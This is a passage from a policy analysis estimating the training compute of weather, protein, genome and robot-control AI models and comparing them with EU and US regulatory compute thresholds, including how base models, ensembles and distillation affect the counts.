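| BEAST (2026) | 0.7 billion | 1,536 GH200, 983,350 updates | About 7.1 × 10^22 | 1.4× below | 140× below | 1,400× below |
| PARADIS (2026) | – | 16 H100, 0.35 chip-years in total | At most 1.1 × 10^22 | 9× below | 900× below | 9,000× below |
| U-Cast (2026) | – | 8.2 H200-days | At most 7.0 × 10^20 | 140× below | 14,000× below | 140,000× below |
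| VistaCast (2026) | 47 million | About 140 A800-hours | At most 1.6 × 10^20 | 640× below | 64,000× below | 640,000× below |

The ceilings use the chips' rated speeds for the low-precision arithmetic common in AI training, in trillions of operations a second: 125 for the V100, 312 for the A100 and A800, and 989 for the H100 and H200. GenCast's figure assumes the faster version of the TPU v5, rated at 459. Most of the parameter counts come from *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026). *U-Cast* (2026) compares the training costs of GenCast, AIFS-CRPS and its own model. *Learning to Advect* (2026) and *VistaCast* (2026) give the costs of PARADIS and VistaCast.

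No weather forecasting model with a usable training record comes close to 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 has the highest upper bound on training compute, at most 1/33 of that figure. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (2026) lists the model's three training stages, the longest of which ran on 1,024 H100 chips for 78 hours.

FourCastNet 3 probably used less than 10^23 FLOP, but published information is not enough to confirm this. It exceeded that figure only if its chips averaged more than a third of their rated speed. AERIS ran at 22% to 38% of rated speed in tests on its main supercomputer, depending on model size, but BEAST averaged only about 5% in actual training. Applying the lowest and highest of these rates to FourCastNet 3 gives a range of 1.4 × 10^22 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

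Whether Pangu-Weather could have passed 10^23 FLOP depends on what counts as one model. Huawei trained four versions, which forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. Each used at most 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so only all four together could have passed 10^23. The same problem arises with an ensemble of 29 separately trained models, whose forecasts meteorologists compare to judge how uncertain the weather is. Each model took 256 A100 chips 16 hours to train, or at most 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP, but the full set may have used as much as 1.3 × 10^23. If a regulator added up the compute for all 29, the ensemble could fall within scope even though no single member would.

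The number of parameters is a poor guide to training compute. FuXi, another global forecasting system, has 4.7 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GraphCast. According to *One2N*'s comparison, its pretraining took about 30 hours on 8 A100 chips. That is at most 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP. Fine-tuning took at most another 4.3 × 10^20 FLOP for each model in the system.

Microsoft's Aurora allows a check on the ceiling method. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *Aurora*, report pretraining it for 150,000 steps on 32 A100 chips. *Geospatial Diffusion-based Evolution Synthesis (GeoDES) for Augmentation of Location-Sparse Phenomena* (2026) calculates that Aurora turns each global input into 259,200 tokens. Assuming each chip handled one input per step, the formula 6 × N × D gives about 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, around 60% of the ceiling. Neither the estimate nor the ceiling includes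 later fine-tuning for tasks such as forecasting air pollution.

BEAST has the best-documented training compute of the 2026 models. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (Kieckhefen, Gutiérrez Hermosillo Muriedas and colleagues, 2026) reports that training took 983,350 updates and that every 89,835 updates took 25.45 hours, so the whole run lasted about 279 hours. At the reported average speed of 70.46 × 10^15 operations a second, that comes to 7.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

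Much of BEAST's compute went into measuring uncertainty. The model stores a range of possible values for each weight instead of a single number, and every update runs the forecast with 96 random draws from those ranges. The developers used this extra compute to better calibrate forecasts of the same atmosphere, so it did not make the model more general.

Newer weather models do not always take more compute to train. U-Cast took three days to train on four H200 chips, and a version that combines several fine-tuned copies matches GenCast's average accuracy when both are scored on a coarse 1.5-degree grid. The two models are not equivalent, because GenCast works on a finer grid, which takes more compute to train on. Still, a developer who wants a good global forecast can now train a model with less than a hundredth of 10^23 FLOP.

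### The AERIS speed record

Supercomputer records make weather models look much closer to the thresholds than these totals do. AERIS, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, is a diffusion model that predicts the weather up to 90 days ahead. In a performance test on 10,080 nodes of the Aurora supercomputer, which shares only a name with Microsoft's model, the training program sustained 10.21 × 10^18 operations a second. Dividing each threshold by that speed shows how soon a run would cross it:

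- 10^23 FLOP after 2.7 hours
- 10^25 FLOP after 11 days
- 10^26 FLOP after 113 days

The record, however, belongs to a version of AERIS with 40 billion parameters. Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues (2025), in *AERIS*, based their forecasting results on a much smaller version with 1.3 billion, which they trained on 3 million images of the global atmosphere. AERIS treats each of the 1,036,800 grid points in an image as a token, so the usual formula applies:

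6 × 1.3 × 10^9 × 1,036,800 × 3 × 10^6 ≈ 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP

The formula is rough, but the speed test suggests it is close. At the record speed, the large version processed 50 images a second using about 2.0 × 10^17 FLOP per image, compared with the formula's 2.5 × 10^17. The working AERIS model therefore used about a quarter of 10^23 FLOP. Aurora could have done that many operations in 40 minutes at the record speed.

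Researchers can set a speed record without finishing the model's training. They choose the test version to keep as many chips as possible busy, which may not be the best way to train a useful model. Kieckhefen and colleagues explain that atmospheric models can generalise poorly once each update uses more than about 16 to 32 examples. The AERIS record used 1,960 examples per update.

A version of BEAST with 2.4 billion parameters reached 3.96 × 10^18 operations a second on 20,480 chips, but training it to completion would have taken too long. The developers instead trained a version with 0.7 billion parameters, which ran at about one fifty-sixth of that speed.

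Hatanpää and colleagues cite a peak of 1.6 × 10^18 operations a second for ORBIT, a 113-billion-parameter climate model from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. At that speed, training would reach 10^25 FLOP in 72 days. *Global Attention with Linear Complexity for Exascale Generative Data Assimilation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer system, STORM, ran at up to 6 × 10^18 operations a second on 74,400 GPUs, which would reach the same total in 19 days. Again, neither speed is evidence that training ran for that long.

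The supply of weather data also limits how much compute a developer can usefully apply. ERA5's six-hourly records for 1979 to 2018 contain about 58,000 states of the atmosphere. Training AERIS on 3 million images therefore uses each state about 50 times. To use far more compute, a developer must repeat the data more, enlarge the model, or add finer grids and simulated weather.

Argonne's researchers are considering larger runs. They estimate that the 40-billion-parameter version could train on its 3 million images in about 15 hours on the full machine, which comes to 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. They were also working on a 13-billion-parameter version, which they expected to need about 1.5 million node-hours, or roughly a week on an entire exascale computer. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AERIS Earth systems model pushes AI for science to new heights* also mentions runs of a week or more.

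1.5 million node-hours would amount to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP at the speed per node that the 13-billion-parameter version reached in tests. This rough estimate is about 17 times what the formula gives for 3 million images, so the node-hours may cover a much longer training schedule or several attempts. If a single run did use that much compute, it would exceed the European Commission's example of a narrow weather model and reach about 40% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Training one forecasting model with 10^26 FLOP would take all of Argonne's Aurora supercomputer nearly four months, at a speed that its researchers have demonstrated only in a test.

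## Training records of protein and genome models

Developers of biological models in the United States had their own compute threshold for about fifteen months, whereas weather modellers have never had one. The lower threshold in Executive Order 14110 covered models trained with more than 10^23 operations "using primarily biological sequence data" (Federal Register, 2023). Biological sequences are chains of chemical units. Proteins are built from 20 common amino acids and DNA from four nucleotides, so researchers can write either as a string of letters. A model can learn from those strings much as a language model learns from text.

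A company training a model above the trigger had to tell the government about its training plans, how it protected the model's weights and the results of its red-team tests, which are deliberate attempts to find dangerous abilities. At first, those results had to include any tests of whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop biological weapons. The order also commissioned a study of biosecurity risks from "generative AI models trained on biological data". The concern was therefore how dangerous a model might be rather than how general it was. However, the provision does not explain the choice of 10^23.

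The biological threshold never became part of a permanent rule. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed regular reporting for models above 10^26 operations. According to the Federal Register (2024), it planned to deal with the biological threshold in "a separate survey". President Trump revoked the order four months later.

### One model above the line

In early 2024 Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* examined nearly a hundred models and found one that had both passed 10^23 FLOP and learned mainly from biological sequences. This was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap. It has 100 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about a trillion tokens, each representing one amino acid. The usual formula gives

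6 × 100 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

That is six times the biological threshold and roughly the scale of GPT-3, which OpenAI had released three years earlier.

The hardware record provides a check on the formula's result. The developers used 768 of Nvidia's A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023. At full rated speed, those chips could have performed about 3.4 × 10^24 operations, so the formula's result implies a utilisation of about 18%. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* gives 30% to 50% as typical of large training runs, so the chips may have been idle for part of the period, or the formula may understate the total. The developers also said that training was continuing, which would raise the final figure. Even if the estimate were three times too high, the model would still be above the threshold.

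Models just below the threshold are harder to classify. Epoch AI found more than a dozen within a factor of ten of it. The largest models of the time, including Meta's protein model ESM2-15B and the Nucleotide Transformer, which learns from DNA, used 10^22 FLOP or more. Even the estimates Epoch AI calls confident allow for the true figure being two and a half times higher, which would put a model estimated at 4 × 10^22 FLOP over the threshold.

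The method used to estimate training compute can also affect whether a model crosses the threshold. For DNABERT, a small model trained on human DNA, Epoch AI calculates 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP from the hardware and 8.1 × 10^19 from the model's size and data. Both estimates are about a thousand times below the threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but for a model near it, the same proportional difference could determine whether the developer had to report.

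Even xTrimoPGLM-100B would probably not have led to a report. The order required companies to report, and the Commerce Department's proposed rule applied only to US persons, a term that included organisations established or located in the United States. Tsinghua and BioMap are Chinese, and the recorded training took place before President Biden signed the order.

### Later models

Several newer models have passed 10^23 FLOP. The table compares them with xTrimoPGLM-100B and some well-known models that may not have passed that level. It shows whether each model meets the wording of the old biological trigger, regardless of the developer's nationality. A dash means the table gives no estimate.

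| Model | Main task | Training FLOP (estimated unless marked) | Would the biological trigger catch it? | Against 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | Analysing and generating protein sequences | About 6 × 10^23 | Yes | 17× below |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters (2024) | Designing proteins from partial descriptions | Over 10^24 (reported) | Yes | Up to 10× below |
| ESM3, open version (2024) | The same, with 1.4 billion parameters | About 1.4 × 10^22 | No | 700× below |
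| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Predicting the structures of molecular complexes | – | Probably not | Below |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters (2025) | Analysing and generating DNA | About 2.2 × 10^24 | Yes | 4.5× below |
| ProGen3, 46 billion parameters (2025) | Generating protein sequences | At most 4.1 × 10^23 | Unclear | At least 24× below |
| RFdiffusion3 | Designing protein structures | – | Probably not | – |
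| ESMFold2 (2026) | Predicting protein structures | – | Unclear | – |

The figure for the large ESM3 model comes from its developer, EvolutionaryScale. *ESM3* describes how the model is trained to fill in hidden parts of a protein's sequence, structure and function. A scientist can then supply a fragment and ask the model for the rest of the protein. In one project, the company made two rounds of 96 designs and found a bright fluorescent protein whose sequence was only 58% similar to that of its closest natural relative.

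EvolutionaryScale converts each three-dimensional structure in ESM3's training data into a string of tokens, and a lawyer could dispute whether those strings count as biological sequence data. That argument would probably not keep ESM3 below the threshold, because the training data included billions of natural proteins, compared with hundreds of millions of synthetic entries that added predicted structures and functions.

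EvolutionaryScale released the weights of a smaller version with 1.4 billion parameters. The large model's 10^24 FLOP and 98 billion parameters imply that it processed about 1.7 trillion tokens. If the small model processed as many, it used about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, a seventh of the threshold. The threshold would then cover the large model, which the company controls, but not the small one, which anyone can download and modify.

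The Arc Institute, a Californian research non-profit, trained Evo 2 on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The model's training compute is the highest in the table, but the order required only companies to report, and a non-profit could have argued that it was not one.

ProGen3, from the biotechnology company Profluent, is a borderline case. Fortune (2025) reported that Profluent had used it to design gene editors that, according to the company, overcame many limitations of the usual CRISPR tool. Profluent trained the largest version on 1.5 trillion amino-acid tokens. Counting all 46 billion parameters gives 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP, but this is an upper limit because the model activates only some of its parameters for each token. Its training compute passed 10^23 FLOP only if the model activated more than about 11 billion parameters per token, or 24% of the total.

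For AlphaFold 3 and RFdiffusion3, the kind of training data matters as much as the amount of compute. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the positions of atoms in proteins and the molecules attached to them, and it learned largely from known structures. The University of Washington's RFdiffusion3 generates new structures, and NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) presents its release as one of a series of steady, incremental improvements. A developer of either kind of model could say that it had not used "primarily" sequence data, however much compute it had used.

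The training compute of the newest models is also hard to determine. In May 2026, Biohub (2026) announced a "world model of protein biology" that can predict structures and design proteins that attach to chosen targets. Unlike world models in robotics, it does not predict how an environment will respond to actions, so the name may mislead. The release includes ESMFold2. The original ESMFold was an adapted protein language model, and if the new one is too, its total depends on whether a regulator counts the language model's compute. Epoch AI does count it, but the order did not address the question. Isomorphic Labs, a company spun out of Google DeepMind, unveiled a rival predictor earlier in 2026 (Scientific American). That model is proprietary, so outsiders have less information for estimating its compute.

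Counting a base model's training compute toward models fine-tuned from it could affect many small tools. Of the 1,196 models in a database that Epoch AI published in 2026, 253 are fine-tuned versions of other models, and 58 of those build on the ESM-2 family. The largest ESM-2 model took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, so its compute alone would not put these 58 models above that threshold. But if researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 or the large ESM3 instead, and the regulator counted the base model's compute, even a tool that only sorted enzymes into families would exceed the threshold.

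### Language models and specialised predictors

Protein language models learn general patterns from huge collections of sequences, and developers can adapt them to many biological tasks. Specialised models, including AlphaFold, predict particular properties such as a protein's shape. Epoch AI found that the top protein language models used about ten times as much training compute as the top specialised models. If the largest protein language models use 10^24 FLOP, the largest specialised models use about 10^23, which is right at the old threshold, and most use far less.

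Training compute for protein and genome models has grown quickly, though growth may have slowed recently. In early 2024 Epoch AI fitted a single trend to six years of biological models and found growth of 8.7 to 10.4 times a year. In 2025 Villalobos and Atanasov, also of Epoch AI, described rapid growth from 2017 to 2021 followed by a marked slowdown.

The more detailed analysis fits a separate trend to each kind of model and allows each growth rate to change once. It uses only models that ranked among the top four of their kind by compute when they appeared. The best fit puts the change in May 2021 for protein language models and in May 2022 for specialised models. After those dates, compute grew by a factor of 3.7 a year for protein language models (uncertainty range 2.0 to 6.0) and 2.2 a year for specialised models (1.1 to 7.4).

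These estimates rest on just 18 language models and 17 specialised ones. When Epoch AI used the top ten models instead of the top four, the ranges widened to 0.7 to 8.3 and 0.3 to 22. A figure below 1 would mean compute was shrinking. The slowdown is also uncertain. A trend with one change in growth rate scored better than a steady trend on a measure that penalises extra complexity, but when Epoch AI repeated the comparison on resampled data, the steady trend sometimes scored better.

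How soon a biological model might reach the general thresholds depends on which of these growth rates holds. A tenfold increase in training compute takes about 1.8 years at the central rate of 3.7 times a year, 3.3 years at the low end of the range and 1.3 years at the high end. ESM3 reached 10^24 FLOP in mid-2024, so at the central rate a protein language model would have reached 10^25 by the spring of 2026. But the largest biological runs reported in Epoch AI's 2026 database are still around 10^24. Either growth at the top has been slower than the central estimate, or larger runs have not been publicly reported.

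The supply of protein data may help explain a slowdown. Epoch AI estimated in early 2024 that public databases held about 7 billion distinct protein sequences. At an average length of 200 amino acids, these amount to 1.4 trillion tokens. A developer who wanted to spend 10^25 FLOP on one pass through all of them would need a model with about 1.2 trillion parameters. With a model the size of ESM3, the developer would need about twelve passes.

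A genome model is more likely than a protein model to pass the general thresholds first, because there is more DNA data to train on and the supply is growing faster. A model trained on Evo 2's 9.3 trillion letters of DNA would need only about 180 billion parameters to reach 10^25 FLOP, 4.5 times as many as Evo 2 has. Between 2022 and 2023, the number of sequences in GenBank, the main American DNA database, rose by 31%, compared with 20% for MGnify, a large collection of protein sequences from environmental samples. Still, Epoch AI thinks the amount and quality of data limit progress in biological AI more than compute does, which gives developers less reason to pay for such a large training run.

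### Biological data inside general models

The old trigger covered only models trained on "primarily" biological sequences. The order did not define "primarily", which most naturally means more than half of the data. Meta's Galactica-120B, a scientific language model published in 2022, was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Its data included UniProt, a protein database, and RefSeq, a collection of reference gene and protein sequences. But most of the data was text, so Epoch AI concludes that the biological trigger probably did not apply.

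A much larger model could train on far more biological data and still fall outside both of the order's thresholds. Developers typically train a model of 10^25 FLOP on about 10 trillion tokens, and all known protein sequences would make up about 14% of that. If compute divides in the same proportion, 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP would go to proteins, which is 14 times the biological threshold and at least comparable with ESM3's whole training run. Neither threshold would apply, because proteins would be a clear minority of the training data and the model's total compute would be a tenth of the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

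Epoch AI suggests, though not from test results, that such a model might match or exceed the abilities of smaller, purely biological models whose developers did have to report. It could also do worse, because it has to use the same parameters for many subjects and its developer may choose a tokenization method that suits English better than proteins. Even so, the reporting requirement would depend on how much unrelated text the developer added, which has no obvious connection with danger.

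A developer could add text to avoid the rule. Suppose xTrimoPGLM-100B had been trained on slightly more than a trillion tokens of text in addition to its trillion protein tokens. Its training compute would have doubled to about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but the rule would no longer have covered it because it would not have been primarily biological. Under most compute-based rules, using more compute normally brings a developer closer to regulation.

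Fine-tuning makes the word "biological" even harder to apply. Llama-molinst-protein-7b began as a general language model from Meta, and other researchers then trained it on instructions about proteins, but its total training data was still mostly text. A regulator would call it biological only if they judged it by its final training stage instead of its whole training history.

The word "sequence" leaves out another part of the field. Protein engineering and small-molecule design make up almost half of the models in Epoch AI's 2026 database. Many drug-design models learn from ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, which are neither proteins nor stretches of DNA. The most widely used training source is the Protein Data Bank, a collection of three-dimensional structures, which appears in 159 of the 1,009 entries that name their data. A developer could use up to 10^26 FLOP to train on such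 data and have a good case that the biological trigger did not apply.

The European Commission's indicative test uses the same figure of 10^23 FLOP but also considers outputs, and it would classify these models almost the opposite way from the American trigger. Galactica would meet the test because it writes text and used enough compute. ESM3 used more compute but would probably fail, because the strings of letters it produces stand for amino acids and can't be used to hold a conversation. The American trigger would catch ESM3 and miss Galactica because its drafters were looking for biological hazard, while the Commission is looking for generality.

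Even ESM3's narrowness is open to some dispute. Epoch AI classes models like it as general-purpose within biology, because researchers can adapt them to predict a protein's structure, its location in a cell, what it interacts with or the effect of a mutation. These could count as several distinct tasks or as one subject. The Commission's treatment of weather models, which also predict many quantities, suggests counting them as one subject, which would make ESM3 narrow.

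### How much of the field has a compute record

All these comparisons come from a small part of the field. Epoch AI's 2026 database covers models released since about September 2024 and gives training compute for "only a small subset" of them. The available figures run from 10^17 FLOP, about what a single chip can do in a day, to 10^24 FLOP. This range evidently excludes the database's frontier language models, since those used far more.

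Earlier, smaller collections were more complete but still had large gaps. The analysis of growth rates drew on 361 models, of which 163 had compute estimates. A June 2025 count found estimates for 147 of 368 models. Biological models vary so much in design that no single formula works for most of them, and Epoch AI has put less effort into estimating their compute than into estimating that of language models.

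Few of the published models with missing compute figures probably exceed 10^23 FLOP. Most models in the database have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. A model with a billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, 12 times the entire stock of protein data. Epoch AI also points out that very large models tend to attract attention. Unpublished models are harder to assess, because drug and biotechnology companies have little reason to describe the ones they use in-house.

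### Errors at 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26

A biological threshold of 10^23 FLOP applies only to models specialised in biology, so if the rule is meant to catch general models, it misclassifies every model it catches. But it catches few models. In early 2024 it would have caught one out of nearly a hundred, and Evo 2, the large ESM3 and perhaps ProGen3 have crossed the threshold since.

Those mistakes would affect a different kind of developer than the higher thresholds do. A run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's price, or closer to $1 million if scaled down from Epoch AI's figure for 10^24 FLOP, which is in the high millions of dollars. A well-funded university group could pay either amount, and universities produce most of the publicly documented biological models. A threshold of 10^26 exempts these groups because they cannot afford a run that large.

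If a compute threshold is meant to identify hazardous models, as the American order's was, then whether it is right to catch xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Evo 2 depends on what they could help someone do. The same test applies to the far larger number of models that fall below a threshold of 10^23, including the smaller open version of ESM3 and most specialised predictors.

The general thresholds show the opposite pattern. No biological model with a published record has reached the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP or the American one of 10^26, so neither has produced a false positive in biology. For the same reason, both miss every hazardous biological model. The European threshold is 4.5 times the training compute of Evo 2, the highest total in the table, and the American threshold is 45 times that total. More training compute would not change the result under current law, because the EU, California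 and New York also require a model to be general.

The general thresholds work better for general models whose training data includes biological data. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the European threshold regardless of how much biological data it was trained on, so no one has to decide what "primarily" means. Under the American order, the same model was below the general threshold and would have met the biological one only if most of its training data had been biological sequences.

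Lowering the biological threshold would reduce the number of missed models only slowly. A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would have caught more than a dozen additional models in early 2024, many of them from academic groups, but it would still have been 100,000 times the smallest training compute totals in Epoch AI's 2026 database.

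## Training records of robotics and world models

Most new robot controllers start from a vision-language model already trained on text and images from the web, whereas weather and protein models are usually trained from scratch. A controller's training compute therefore has two parts, the compute used to train the base model and the compute used for robot training. Some controllers exceed 10^23 FLOP only if both parts count.

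### From a language model to a robot arm

A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text. Developers turn one into a vision-language-action model by training it further on recordings of robots at work. Each recording pairs camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", with the movements that a human operator made the robot perform.

*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes several ways to make a network designed for words produce movements. Google's RT-2, which introduced the term "vision-language-action model" in 2023, writes movements as text tokens. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, adds a smaller set of weights, called an action expert, that produces a burst of smooth movements at once. Developers then usually fine-tune the model for a particular robot or task.

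A robot has to react quickly, which limits the size of its base model. The 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 could produce only one to three actions a second, even on cloud hardware. Most of the recent controllers have 3 to 7 billion parameters, and a newer group has fewer than one billion.

Robotics developers also have little reason to pay for a frontier model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that small vision-language models already understand commands and recognise objects well enough for current robots. Another version of the essay, ameliakmichael's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog*, cites π0 and Figure AI's Helix, which use open base models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters respectively.

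### The robot training on its own

OpenVLA, an open controller with 7 billion parameters, has one of the clearest records. *OpenVLA* (2024) reports 21,500 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100. At full rated speed that is

21,500 × 3,600 × 312 × 10^12 ≈ 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP

or about a quarter of 10^23. Two other controllers used less than half as much. *EdgeVLA* (2025) reports about five days on 80 A100 chips, and *LAP* (2026) about 50 hours on 64 of Google's TPU v6e chips. Each comes to at most 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

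The largest robot-training run with a usable record is the one for GR00T N1, Nvidia's controller for humanoid robots. *GR00T N1* (2025) reports roughly 50,000 H100 chip-hours, which is at most 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP at the chips' rated speed. The run passed 10^23 FLOP only if the chips averaged more than 56% of that speed, which is near the top of the usual range for language models.

For π0, Epoch AI estimates 6.1 × 10^22 FLOP, but that figure probably includes the base. Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours of robot data for the model, which *H-VLA* (2026) counts as 903 million timesteps. If each timestep takes about 800 tokens, mostly for camera images, one pass through the data with π0's 3.3 billion parameters costs

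6 × 3.3 × 10^9 × 800 × 903 × 10^6 ≈ 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP

The remaining 4.7 × 10^22 could train a 3-billion-parameter base on about 2.6 trillion tokens, a plausible amount. The split is rough because the token count and the single pass are both assumptions.

The table separates the two parts where the records allow it. As before, "at most" assumes full rated speed.

| Controller | Base model | Base compute (estimated) | Added robot training (estimated) | Total |
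|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (2024) | Llama 2 7B and two image encoders | 8.4 × 10^22 for Llama 2 | At most 2.4 × 10^22 | At most 1.1 × 10^23, without the encoders |
| π0 (2024) | Open model, 3 billion parameters | About 4.7 × 10^22 | About 1.4 × 10^22 per pass | 6.1 × 10^22 |
| π0.5 (2025) | – | – | – | 6.1 × 10^22 |
| Helix (2025) | Open model, 7 billion parameters | – | – | 8.8 × 10^22 |
| GR00T N1 (2025) | Eagle-2 | – | At most 1.8 × 10^23 | – |
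| Gemini Robotics (2025) | Gemini | – | – | – |
| EdgeVLA (2025) | Small language model | – | At most 1.1 × 10^22 | – |
| LAP-3B (2026) | – | – | At most 1.1 × 10^22 | – |
| GR00T N1.7 (2026) | Cosmos-Reason2-2B | Perhaps 3.7 × 10^23 | – | – |
| Model in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) | Qwen2.5-7B | About 8 × 10^23 | At most 3.3 × 10^21 per day | Over 8 × 10^23 |

Several of the gaps exist because developers leave out details needed to estimate training compute. Google does not give the size of Gemini Robotics, so outsiders can't apply the usual formula. Nvidia published a paper on the first GR00T N1 but has described later versions only in release notes. Physical Intelligence says that π*0.6, a later model in its series, learned from "tens of thousands of hours" of data. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports using 256 Nvidia H20 chips but not for how long,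 so readers can calculate only the maximum compute per day. At that rate, the robot training would need about a month to reach 10^23 FLOP.

The scarcity of robot data keeps these totals low. At π0's ratio of compute to hours of data, a developer would need about 7 million hours of recordings, or 800 years of continuous robot operation, to use 10^25 FLOP in one pass. Larger models, repeated passes and video of people, which is much easier to collect, would reduce that figure. Nvidia added 20,000 hours of video of people to the training data for GR00T N1.7.

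Some controllers need very little robot training. VLA-Adapter, built on a base of half a billion parameters, trains in eight hours on a single consumer-grade chip. On a card like Nvidia's RTX 4090, that is at most about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, or one twenty-thousandth of 10^23 FLOP.

### Counting the base

Whether OpenVLA crosses the 10^23 FLOP threshold may depend on which parts of its training are counted. *Don't Run with Scissors* (2025) identifies its language part as Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained on about 2 trillion tokens. The formula gives 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP for that model. At 20% to 60% utilisation, the robot training brings the total to between 8.9 and 9.8 × 10^22. These figures exclude the training of the two image encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, which could put the total over the threshold. Even without the encoders, the gap between the total and the threshold is well within the 30% error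 that the European Commission allows.

With a newer base model, the compute a controller inherits is enough to pass 10^23 FLOP on its own. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 18 trillion tokens, using roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Developers now train even very small language models on trillions of tokens. In its guidelines, the European Commission calculates 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP for an unnamed model with 600 million parameters and 3.7 × 10^23 for one with 1.7 billion, both trained on 36 trillion tokens. GR00T N1.7's base is similar in size to the larger model. If its language part was trained on as much text, the controller inherited nearly 4 × 10^23 FLOP before Nvidia trained it on any robot data.

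A robot model is much less likely to inherit 10^25 FLOP of training compute from a small base model. A 7-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 240 trillion tokens to use that much. Among older robot systems, Google's PaLM-E, from 2023, comes closest to that figure. It has 562 billion parameters and plans a robot's actions without controlling its motors directly. Its language model, PaLM, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a quarter of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

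The Commission counts inherited compute toward the 10^25 threshold, but its guidelines are less clear about the 10^23 threshold. For the lower threshold, they count compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". Training the base model updated parameters that the robot controller still contains, so the natural reading includes that compute. A developer could still argue that only its own updates count, because the guidelines mention inherited weights only for the higher threshold.

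A good reason to count the base model's training compute is that some of a robot's abilities can come from it. Nvidia kept the language part of GR00T N1 frozen while training the rest on robot data, so the controller's ability to interpret instructions came entirely from earlier training. Counting only the robot training would leave out all the compute behind that ability. But a robot that sorts parcels may use very little of what its base model learned about history or programming, and including the base model's compute would then give a large total that has little to do with what the robot can do.

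Whether the controller is still general depends on which of the base model's other abilities remain. Training an action expert can damage the base model's knowledge. Because that knowledge helps the robot, developers protect it by mixing web questions and image captions into the robot data, or by stopping the action expert's training from changing the base model. These techniques may also preserve enough general ability to weaken a claim that the controller is narrow. The European Commission has said that a model can still be general-purpose after a developer modifies it to be particularly good at one task.

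The indicative test also depends on whether a model can generate language. π0.5 writes a short subtask before it moves, and Gemini Robotics 1.5 reasons in words between actions. VLA-0, another controller, outputs its movements as numbers in text. A controller would have a strong claim to the exception for narrow models if it writes only numbers, but a weaker one if it can still discuss a photograph.

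Developers can also use distillation to transfer a large model's abilities without its training compute counting toward the new model's total. Google describes the main part of Gemini Robotics as a distilled version of a larger robotics model based on Gemini 2.0. Epoch AI thinks that Gemini 2.0 Pro, one member of that family, probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. If Google had started from those weights, all of that compute would have counted toward the robot model's total. The Commission excludes a teacher model's training, so the only earlier compute that counts for a distilled model is the compute used to produce any weights it started from.

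Synthetic data complicates the count further. For GR00T N1, Nvidia used video generators to make about 827 hours of synthetic robot video, which took about 105,000 GPU-hours on L40 chips. At the chips' peak speed, that is 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP, more than a third of the upper bound on the robot model's training compute. The Commission would count it toward the 10^25 threshold only if Nvidia kept the video private. It would not count toward the 10^23 threshold, because generating the video did not update any parameters.

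Exploratory experiments, which the Commission also leaves out, can use far more compute than the final run. LAP's development included about 200 large training runs, which together took at least 80 times as long as training one final model. If the hardware had run at full speed, those runs would have used about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and training that one model would have used at most about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

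### When a robot company becomes responsible for the base

The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as the provider of the modified version, and so legally responsible for it, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Without this relative threshold, a small robotics firm that fine-tuned a large model could owe the same duties as the developer of a frontier model.

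Suppose a robotics company builds on a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. It becomes a provider only if its own training exceeds

10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 19 times the most compute Nvidia could have used for GR00T N1's robot training. At the speed Meta reached with Llama 3.1, that much compute would take 2.3 million H100 hours, 46 times the hours Nvidia reported. So the robotics company does not become the provider, even though the finished controller's total exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

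The one-third rule is easier to trigger with a base model that took less compute to train. A third of Llama 2 7B's training compute is 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and OpenVLA's robot training took at most 2.4 × 10^22. For Qwen2.5-7B, a third is about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take 256 H20 chips nearly three months at full speed. The Commission defends the relative threshold by arguing that modifying a larger model with the same amount of data takes more compute. A fixed threshold would therefore treat the same modification differently depending on the size of the base model.

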